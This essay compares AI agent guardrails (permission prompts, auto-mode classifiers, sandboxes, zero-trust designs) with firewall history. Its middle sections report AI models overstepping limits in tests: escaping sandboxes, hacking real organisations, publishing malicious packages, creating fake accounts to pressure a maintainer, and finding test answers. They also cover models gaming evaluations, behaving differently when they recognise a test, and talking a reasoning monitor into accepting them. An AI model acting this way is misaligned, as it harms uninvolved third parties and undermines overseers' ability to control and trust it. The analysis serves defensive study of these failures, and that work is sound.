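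Claude Code originally handled the problem of writing rules by asking the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

If one command in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. A controlled experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests. Auto mode, the classifier that approves actions in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

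The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. So fatigue matters, but even fresh testers let about five in six through. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers were working in a test environment where mistakes wouldn't harm them. Developers protecting their own files would presumably be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

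Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users also wrote rules to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

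These rules closely resemble the "any service" rules in Wool's firewalls, and people probably write them for the same reason. A narrow rule interrupts somebody's work right away, while a broad one has no downside until something goes wrong.

Anthropic's sandbox lets commands run without approval if they stay within its limits on files and network access. This cut the number of prompts by 84%, so users can give each remaining prompt more thought. But Anthropic acknowledges that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

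In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. This is an improvement on Check Point's firewalls, whose upgrades carried old mistakes forward. The broad rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

### Forty false alarms

An automatic approver can block harmless actions or miss ones it should stop. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

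How users experience these rates depends on how often agents are overeager, which the tests did not measure. The table assumes that 20 of every 10,000 commands are overeager and shows the results for the classifier's quick first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager commands caught | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Overeager commands missed | 1.3 | 3.4 |
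| Harmless commands blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 29% |

The full classifier blocks only one harmless command in 250, but about 40 of its 57 blocks are false alarms because harmless commands far outnumber overeager ones. The share of correct blocks would be 4% if 2 commands in 10,000 were overeager, and 81% if 200 were.

If a person had to review all 57 blocks, they would soon learn that most of them are mistakes. A reviewer who overrode nine in ten without looking closely would let through about 15 of the 17 overeager commands. The quick decision alone misses fewer dangerous commands, but it would produce 867 alarms, which hardly anyone would keep reading.

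Claude Code avoids much of this problem because the alarm goes to the agent, which can try another route, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier's performance also did not change with session length, which is one of the better reasons to expect agent guardrails to avoid a problem that people have with alarms.

The number of blocks is poor evidence that a guardrail is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode was useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless commands would also have about a 10% chance of including a block.

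The miss rate can also be much higher on difficult cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the permitted and forbidden targets were deliberately easy to confuse. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. Some of these never reached the classifier, but among the kinds of action the classifier is supposed to check, the miss rate was still 70%. Because the test was designed to be hard, 81% is not an estimate of everyday performance, but it does suggest that the 17% figure depends heavily on the cases sampled.

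### The price of a strict filter

A filter that blocks too much can make an agent much less useful. When there was no attack, the injection detector that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested halved the share of tasks the agent completed, to 41%. It still let about 8% of attacks succeed.

The detector's greater strictness did not provide more protection. In the same tests, a defence that limited the agent's tools let about 7% of attacks succeed, slightly fewer than the detector did, and the agent still completed 73% of its tasks. This ranking may not hold against an attacker who adapts. But an owner who sees half of the agent's work fail is likely to turn the detector off, much as buyers once passed over application gateways that interrupted work.

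According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were getting tired of prompts and moving toward bypassing the checks entirely. When people can switch a guardrail off, its protection depends on how many leave it on.

### When the guard runs the attacker's code

A flaw in a guardrail's own code can defeat it, however good its rules are and however careful its users. A bug in Claude Code let a project's settings run commands before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It was one of three such vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, and it could affect a developer who downloaded a stranger's project just to review a proposed change.

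In the other two cases, the program also processed material from the folder too early, and the same fix worked. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

Neither a better model nor more attentive users would have closed these holes. Firewalls had a similar weakness. Smap's developers kept it small for this reason, and many of the firewalls in Wool's first study exposed their own controls to insecure protocols. Agent guardrails have more to protect because they read project files, settings and tool descriptions written by strangers.

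### What buyers can learn from a certificate

In 2025, three established security companies announced that they were buying guardrail start-ups: Check Point was buying Lakera, F5 was buying CalypsoAI, and SentinelOne was buying Prompt Security. The purchases suggest that these companies expect customers to want guardrails as part of a larger security product, as happened with firewalls. They provide little evidence of how well the guardrails work.

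Agent makers also compete with the start-ups. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode's classifier uses, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own automatic reviewer. A separate guardrail company now has to offer more than what comes with the agent, perhaps by covering agents from several makers. Wool's first study suggests that the agent makers' choices will matter most for ordinary users, because a default protects people who never write a rule.

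Buyers have trouble comparing these products, as firewall buyers did. The National Computer Security Association certified firewalls in the 1990s, and Ingham and Forrest report that for a time it did so using security scanners, which probe for known weaknesses. Passing showed that a product could withstand those probes as the testers had configured it, but not that a customer's rules matched the customer's policy. Every rule set in Wool's studies ran on a product from one of two leading vendors, yet most still had many security gaps.

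Ranum argued that each organisation needs different tests because each needs a different firewall. An expert would study the organisation's policy and then check whether the installed firewall enforced it. Ingham and Forrest agree that this is valuable but note that it is expensive and slow.

Likewise, even a perfect guardrail benchmark would leave out the rules that a customer's employees have added and the accounts they have connected. In the outside test that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex's automatic reviewer and none succeeded against auto mode. The testers used their own browser connection for both agents, so they did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

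### Could a model write the rules?

Language models that draft rules for each task, as in Progent and Sapien, should ease the difficulty Chapman described. Wool suspected that the worst firewalls had long histories and a succession of administrators. Short-lived policies may also avoid the problems that come with age, because they have little time to accumulate leftover rules.

Permanent policies could get worse if a model can add a hundred rules in a minute, because companies may end up with rule sets that nobody reads. Wool's results came from rules that people wrote, so they do not show whether models would make more errors as complexity grows. Someone would still need a tool like Fang to find out what the finished rules allow.

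Knowing what the user wants is the harder problem. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had missed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A model that drafts a policy from the same request also has to infer what the user agreed to.

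A written policy at least lets the user correct the guess before the agent acts. Ana's assistant could tell her that it will read her inbox, open one web page and send one email to Tom. There is some reason to think she would read this, because Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them but only 3% of its requests for permission. Some users surely rejected plans because they wanted the work done differently, not because they were worried about security. If Ana saw a summary like this before every small errand, she would probably start approving it without reading, as users already do with permission prompts.

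## What changes when the party behind the filter can reason?

Carelessly written rules and tired users leave gaps in guardrails. People usually worry that an attacker will find these gaps, but an agent can also find one by itself and use it because that is the easiest way to finish its task. Firewall history can help predict this behavior only if something similar happened on networks.

### Somebody always stood behind the packets

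In a way, firewalls have faced parties who can reason from the start, because there were people behind the packets. Darmohray describes a university administrator who set up a few packet filters to block the most dangerous services, including incoming Telnet. The students responded by publishing their own list of port numbers, which assigned Telnet to the last four digits of somebody's telephone extension. Most of the new ports were among the high ones that a simple packet filter leaves open, so the traffic got through.

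The students were among the people the filter protected. They meant no harm but had worked out what the rule actually checked. Companies also faced insiders with worse motives.

Writing for the security vendor Sophos, McKerchar applies the same view to AI in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. An OpenAI test agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. McKerchar calls this "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. McKerchar is right about the remedy, because an agent with no route to the internet can't break into anything there, however well it reasons.

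It is less convincing about the cause. The students on the campus did the reasoning, and their computers only ran the commands they typed. When a filter blocked an ordinary program, the program stopped with an error or tried the alternatives its author had written into it. An agent blocked by the same filter can look for a route that no programmer listed, even if its owner doesn't want it to.

Suppose Ana's company forbids her assistant to email the confidential price list to outsiders, and Tom, an outsider, asks for a price. The assistant tries to email him the list, and the guardrail blocks the email. The assistant then sends Tom a calendar invitation with the prices in the notes. Ana didn't ask for this workaround and no stranger planted an instruction to use it, but the assistant followed the literal wording of the email rule.

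Anthropic has seen its models do similar things. They have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's saved history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happens.

### Break-ins during security tests

Much more detailed evidence comes from tests that went wrong in 2026. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a target computer and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and reported in July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a testing partner had misconfigured its environment and left the connection open.

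Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic published its assessment of all four in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
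- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for the fictional one in its exercise, which had a similar name. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the machine and broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

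Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it was doing. In July the company said the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but by September it thought this explanation too generous. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run separately, and they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue.

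A skilled person could match the pace of the attack for a while. The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,880 actions, and the runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which works out at one to three actions a minute. But a person would be unlikely to spend most of that time repeatedly trying to publish one package when they could ask the organisers whether the exercise was broken. A company can also run many copies of an agent at once, which no group of students could match.

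Other developers have had similar incidents. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that a mistake by Meta's evaluation partner gave a model internet access, and that the model then hacked an outside organisation. Meta's statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) compares the case to those at other companies. NBC News reported in September that Google had confirmed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

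All of these tests were about hacking, so the models had been told to break into something, and Anthropic's tests ran without the safeguards in its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but it is less reassuring about detours in general, because a model that digs up the answers to a coding test has found an unintended route without being told to attack anything.

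### What the UK institute found when it replayed an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in the same month, except that it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute was testing models with some safety filters disabled to see what they could do. On 28 July its security team found the problem through a fairly traditional check on outgoing traffic, which showed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. The models' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

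Mythos 5 took the worst actions. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine out of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation to find out what would have stopped it. When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They tested nine different numbers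 of clarifications, running Mythos 5 from the edited summary 25 times for each.

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. Given about four of them, it usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Given all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

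A model can state a rule correctly when asked and then break it during a task. A firewall may have the wrong rule or parse a packet incorrectly, but it doesn't fail in this way. A model's answer to a question about its limits is therefore poor evidence that it will keep to them halfway through a long task.

The institute also wrote 100 new scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Each gave the model a permitted target in a simulated exercise, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party.

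| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
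| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached a length limit before they finished. The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5. When explaining why it held back, GPT-5.5 mostly cited difficulties, which a more capable model might overcome, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm.

### When the model knows it is a test

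The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the newer models have better values or are just better at recognising a test.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, recognises a share *a* of tests, and attacks at a rate *p* the rest of the time. The test then measures

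*m* = (1 − *a*) × *p*

Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs. Assuming it never attacked when it recognised a test, its attack rate in scenarios it took for real would be 2% if it recognised half the scenarios as tests, and 50% if it recognised 98% of them. The 1% result fits both cases, and researchers can't measure well how often a model recognises tests, because it may do so without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

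Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test. A model that believes its targets are fake may attack them because nobody would suffer, and might behave better with real ones. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. This excuse deserves limited credit, though, because in July Mythos 5 also said its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows it is in one.

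The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In Anthropic's own replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, far above their rates of 1% and 0.3% in the institute's scenarios. In every case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

An installed packet filter handled a given packet the same way in the laboratory and in the office, although a vendor could tune a product to the probes that a certification laboratory was known to use. Engineers could therefore test a rule once and rely on the result until someone changed the rule. An agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a good result is weaker evidence the more easily the agent can tell that it is being tested.

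More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute put in a sandbox in April 2026, with countermeasures to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. The open internet is the most realistic test environment, but testing there let the institute's models attack strangers.

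### An agent can cooperate

An agent's ability to reason also gives its owner options that no network administrator had with a workstation, most obviously training. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced it on a separate evaluation. Alignment here means reliably acting as the developers intend and respecting the limits they set. The training result is the best reason to think that the newer models' improvement isn't only a matter of recognizing when they are being tested. Anthropic and the UK institute seem to differ only slightly on this, since Anthropic also warns against reading too much into simulations, though XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as disagreeing.

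An owner can also explain a limit to the agent. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 responded poorly when it had to draw its own conclusions from the facts, and much better when a plain prohibition was added. The UK researchers didn't test the prohibition without the facts, so they can't say how well it would work alone. Giving the agent both the rule and the reason takes one more sentence.

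However, instructions lose their effect over time. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how many steps Mythos 5 took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Steps since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A firewall rule works as well on the millionth packet as on the first. A reminder to this model lost more than half of its effect in three steps, and the incidents lasted hundreds or thousands of steps. The runtime could repeat the reminder whenever the agent is refused, which is probably when it is most needed. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether a model would start to ignore repeated reminders.

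The most encouraging result came from further replays in which the internal research model was allowed to give up. Anthropic told it that it could end the task with a certain command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the replay started from the point where its target disappeared, the model used the command every time within four steps. When the replay started later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it did so within ten steps only 40% of the time. An agent should therefore know from the start how to report an obstacle. Ana's assistant could tell her that it isn't allowed to send Tom the price list, and she could decide whether to ask her manager.

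The campus administrator had no such arrangement with the students, and learned what they needed when they bypassed the filter. This result comes from a single model in a replay, and a model as persistent in finishing tasks as Mythos 5 might not accept the offer. But the change is easy to make, and it removes a pressure that seems to have contributed to at least two of the four incidents.

### A guard that can be persuaded

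A guard that reasons can handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If the company's rule covers only email, ordinary code will let the calendar invitation through. A language model that knows the rule's purpose could see that an invitation full of prices defeats that purpose. Firewall administrators had nothing this adaptable, so someone had to discover each new route and write another rule.

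Anthropic checked afterwards which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyberattack classifiers in its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A third safeguard, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught two. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

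Here the agent under supervision, rather than an outsider, wrote the misleading text, and Anthropic found no evidence that the agent was knowingly deceiving anyone. The network inspection systems of 1998 could misread traffic, but nobody could use an argument to persuade them to approve it.

Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's reasoning, for this reason, but it still missed one of the three, so hiding the reasoning isn't a complete fix. Järviniemi and colleagues say that reading the reasoning was crucial to understanding their incident, so it makes sense to keep it for investigators while withholding it from the guard that approves actions.

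The fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same training as the model in the incident but judged most of the evidence correctly, presumably because they hadn't spent hours pursuing a plan that depended on the wrong answer. This suggests another precaution, which is to have the guard start without the agent's history. That may be enough for the guard to notice evidence the agent has explained away, even if both are the same model. The copies only labelled evidence, though, and didn't have to decide whether to block anything.

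### What breaks and what only speeds up

Several predictions from firewall history still hold for agents that can reason, but they come true sooner. Attackers and developers looked for whatever routes a firewall permitted, and agents do the same during ordinary work. Demand for guardrails that track earlier steps should also grow, because an agent may gradually move out of scope.

One expectation from firewalls does not hold for agents. A hole in a firewall could sit unused for years because the machines behind the firewall weren't looking for it. Most of the companies in Wool's studies had serious errors in their rules, and many presumably never suffered for it. A company that gives an agent equally careless rules can't count on the same luck, because the agent tests them whenever a task is difficult. More companies will find their mistakes early, some when an agent gets around a rule harmlessly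 and others through an incident.

A second change is that there may be less pressure to loosen controls. Firewalls were loosened because people complained about blocked work, but if an agent quietly finds another way, nobody complains. The owner may then conclude that the guardrail is strict and causes no problems, when neither is true. Strict controls could therefore last longer with agents, but only if someone counts the refusals and checks what the agent did next.

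The third change is in what a test can establish, and it affects only the parts of a system that reason. A proxy that blocks unapproved destinations behaves the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test, so engineers can still check it as they checked packet filters. They need to try requests that the agent has never made, because its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what it will try later. No comparable check exists for a model's judgement, including a guard model's. This is a strong reason to put the most important limits in ordinary code, and it agrees with Anthropic's advice to contain the environment first and steer the model second.

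### Will better models shrink the problem?

Some evidence suggests that models will respect limits they could get around. Anthropic's models went from a 60% attack rate in the UK institute's scenarios to 1% or less within months, and the training experiments offer a plausible cause. If developers can teach a model this restraint, the agent will behave less like the students and more like a conscientious employee, and there will be fewer actions for the guardrail to block.

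OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction on the same scenarios, from 0% to 7% to 32%, as they became more capable. Anthropic argues that capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model to date and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, whose skill leads climbers to more dangerous places.

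These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different factors in an agent's expected harm. That harm is roughly the chance that the agent oversteps on a given task, times the number of tasks, times the damage each time it oversteps. If a new model is half as likely to overstep on a given task, and its owner responds by giving it three times as many tasks and access to systems where overstepping does twice as much damage, the expected harm triples.

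Owners do seem to give agents more access when the model behaves well. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services had become routine, although it would have rejected the idea outright a year earlier. Training may well keep lowering the chance of trouble on each task, but it is hard to know by how much because models can recognize tests. The damage from a single failure depends on what the agent can reach, and owners have a reason to let a well-behaved model reach more.

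## Does zero trust carry over to agents?

Zero trust limits what each user, device and program can reach, so it could also limit the damage from an agent that goes wrong. For it to work, the system must identify the principal (the person, device or program making a request), checking each request on its own must catch most of the harm, and every request must go through a checkpoint that can refuse it. Google's BeyondCorp largely met these conditions with a device inventory, a sign-on system and a proxy.

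A gateway can easily control the calls of an agent that works only through tools on other machines. It holds the credentials for those tools, so any call that bypasses it fails. An agent with a command shell on a user's computer is harder to confine, because any program there may offer another route. Anthropic runs Claude Cowork's code in a virtual machine, but it moved locally installed tool servers outside it, partly because some need to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

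### Whose credentials does the agent use?

The fastest way to set up Ana's assistant is to give it her password or run it under her account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes both arrangements as common. Either way, every service treats the assistant as Ana, so it can do anything she can do, and the logs don't show which of them did it. A shop or bank that Ana uses may not know that an agent is involved.

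The alternative is to give the assistant its own identity, with a registered name and a secret key to prove it. The assistant uses the key to get temporary tokens that list what the holder may do. Ana's company could issue a token that allows one email to Tom from Ana's account and expires after ten minutes.

Many agents use API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs and much weaker protection. NIST warns that these keys give broad access to a service and often end up in configuration files and logs, where other people can copy them. An ordinary token may expire sooner, but it also works for whoever holds it. A sender-constrained token works only for a program that can prove it has the right secret key, so a thief can't use a copied token without that key. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* combines these ideas in a token that the system creates for one task, binds to its holder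 and lets expire when the task ends.

The agent can still get around this arrangement by asking Ana for her password when its own token isn't enough. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask the user questions, but its rules warn against using this feature to request sensitive information.

Anthropic gives Cowork a separate token for each session, but it has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions. It thinks the answer may be a blend of the two, and an old problem in computer security suggests that this is right.

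### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, based on an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to distinguish them.

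An agent with broad permissions of its own can make the same mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government agencies, describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs. Its identity is genuine and its permissions cover the deletion, but the person who asked had no right to order it.

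A separate identity therefore makes the records clearer but can give people access they shouldn't have. The usual remedy is to allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit:

*allowed* = *P*(user) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task)

The person outside the IT group can't delete logs, so an agent acting for that person can't either. This restriction doesn't help Ana much when a stranger's email misleads her assistant. Services still treat the assistant as acting for Ana, so only the limits of the task can block what the stranger wants.

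### Four authorised requests

Even limits on the task may not be enough. Suppose Ana's company lets her assistant update supplier records and pay invoices of up to 2,000 euros, and Ana asks it to deal with the day's supplier mail. The mail includes a real invoice from Tom for 1,800 euros and a stranger's email claiming that Tom's company has changed banks.

| Request | What the check finds | Decision |
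|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier mail | Ana may read her own mail | allow |
| Change the bank account in Tom's supplier record | The task includes keeping records up to date | allow |
| Approve Tom's invoice | The invoice is real and below the limit | allow |
| Pay the invoice | The invoice has approval, and the account matches the supplier record | allow |

The stranger receives 1,800 euros without stealing a credential. The last check does not prevent this because it compares the account with a record that the assistant has just changed. The assistant is again a confused deputy, since the stranger could not have changed the record directly.

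The company could forbid any task that changes a supplier's bank details from also paying that supplier. To enforce this, the decision point needs a record of earlier requests. Cloudflare's design records which sensitive resources a task has accessed, and this record can only reduce what the task may still do. The record resembles a firewall's state table, but somebody has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance. An agent with 50 functions has 2,450 possible sequences of two different functions and 117,600 of three. Most of these sequences are harmless, but nobody will review them all.

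### A fixed rule for delegated work

Agents also pass work to other agents, which can create permission problems. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a user *U* who gives a task to agent *A*. *A* passes part of it to *B*, and *B* passes a smaller part to *C*, which tries to use a protected tool. If an attacker takes over *A*, *C*'s credential remains valid, so checking *C* alone would not reveal the attack.

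Agent-ZTA first sets a permanent limit on *C*. If *S* is the set of actions that each delegation permits, then *C*'s delegated authority *D* can't exceed what all three have in common:

*D* ⊆ *S*(*U*→*A*) ∩ *S*(*A*→*B*) ∩ *S*(*B*→*C*)

If a user or agent passes on permission to read and write but not to delete, an agent further down the chain can never delete through that chain. The actions this agent may take must always stay within the delegated permissions, but they can be restricted further when something goes wrong.

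Whenever *C* requests an action, an enforcement point intercepts the call. A decision point verifies the chain of delegation and checks that the action is within *D*. It then looks up security reports on *C* and on the earlier agents relevant to the action. It permits the call only if every check succeeds, and refuses it if a report is missing or outdated.

Khan and Syed work through several cases in which *C* starts with permission to read and write:

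| Situation | What *C* may do |
|---|---|
| All reports are normal | Read and write |
| A monitor reports that *A* is degraded | Read only |
| The required report on *A* is missing | No writing |
| *C* has taken in untrusted content | No writing in this branch of the work |

In the last case the system also reassesses *B*'s work that depends on *C*, while unrelated tasks continue normally.

No language model takes part in these decisions, so a refusal doesn't depend on the agent obeying it. This is an advantage because Claude Mythos 5 could describe an attack as out of scope and carry it out anyway. However, Khan and Syed have not built the system or measured anything. Their cases follow from their own rules, which shows that the rules are consistent but not that they would contain an attack.

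Agent-ZTA also relies on another system to detect that an agent is in trouble. In Ana's case, that system would have to recognise the stranger's email as suspicious, which is the hard part. Without a warning, Agent-ZTA would allow all four requests. It also can't stop an action already under way, and late reports would block legitimate work.

### Language models as the policy engine

A design with almost the same name puts language models in charge of the decision. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built a policy engine from nine agents. One coordinates the others. Three check identity, certificates and threats, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If none does, the coordinator can consult five more about matters such as the condition of the device. Each agent looks up the relevant policies and returns a trust score *s* and its confidence *c*, both between 0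 and 1. The system then takes an average weighted by confidence:

*T* = Σ*cs* / Σ*c*

It allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network, for example 0.70 for less sensitive areas and 0.85 for more sensitive ones.

This average can hide a low score from one agent. Suppose three agents each give a score of 1 with confidence 0.95, and one of the five supporting agents gives 0.2 with confidence 0.5. *T* is then 2.95 / 3.35, or about 0.88, so the request passes even the stricter threshold.

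Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests in a simulated military network. They also expressed the same policies in ordinary if-then rules.

| | Language-model agents | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95.0% | 100% |
| Time for one request | 46 to 134 seconds | Less than 1 millisecond |

The agents wrongly granted three requests and wrongly refused five. The paper gives the number of requests they should have refused as 80 in the text and 78 in the results table, but this discrepancy doesn't change the number of mistakes.

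The delay would make the prototype unusable for most agents. If every check took 134 seconds, the checks would add more than seven hours to a task with 200 tool calls. Roy and colleagues ran the model, Llama 3.1, without a graphics processor, and they expect better hardware to reduce the delay a great deal.

They see autonomy as the main benefit, because the agents can decide without an administrator writing a rule first. They also expect agents to cope better with new threats, but the test could not show this because ordinary rules decided every request correctly. They did not test planted instructions or other adversarial input. They point out that one compromised agent can block access but can't grant it alone. That protection may be weaker than it sounds, because all nine agents use the same model, so a text that misleads one may mislead the rest.

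Agent-ZTA's approach is the better foundation. Agentic-ZTA has more evidence behind it, but that evidence favours the rules. A language model could still be useful as a second check that can block actions the rules allow but can't override their refusals, so fooling the model wouldn't let the agent exceed the rules. Cloudflare proposes a similar division of labour with Google's Beyond Zero, which uses a reasoning engine for each authorisation decision. Cloudflare's design would limit the permissions that the engine has to judge.

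### Guidance that binds nobody

The six-agency guidance, published in May 2026, comes closest to an official standard. Australia's cyber security centre led the work, and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom contributed. They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry, and that systems refuse any agent that lacks either. They also recommend that credentials expire when the job ends and that a central decision point check every request.

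The agencies explain the last recommendation with the example of a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to call sensitive account functions. Checking the agent's permissions again on each call could have stopped this.

They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance isn't binding, and companies are already ignoring this advice. At Anthropic, for example, agents routinely have enough access to take down an internal service.

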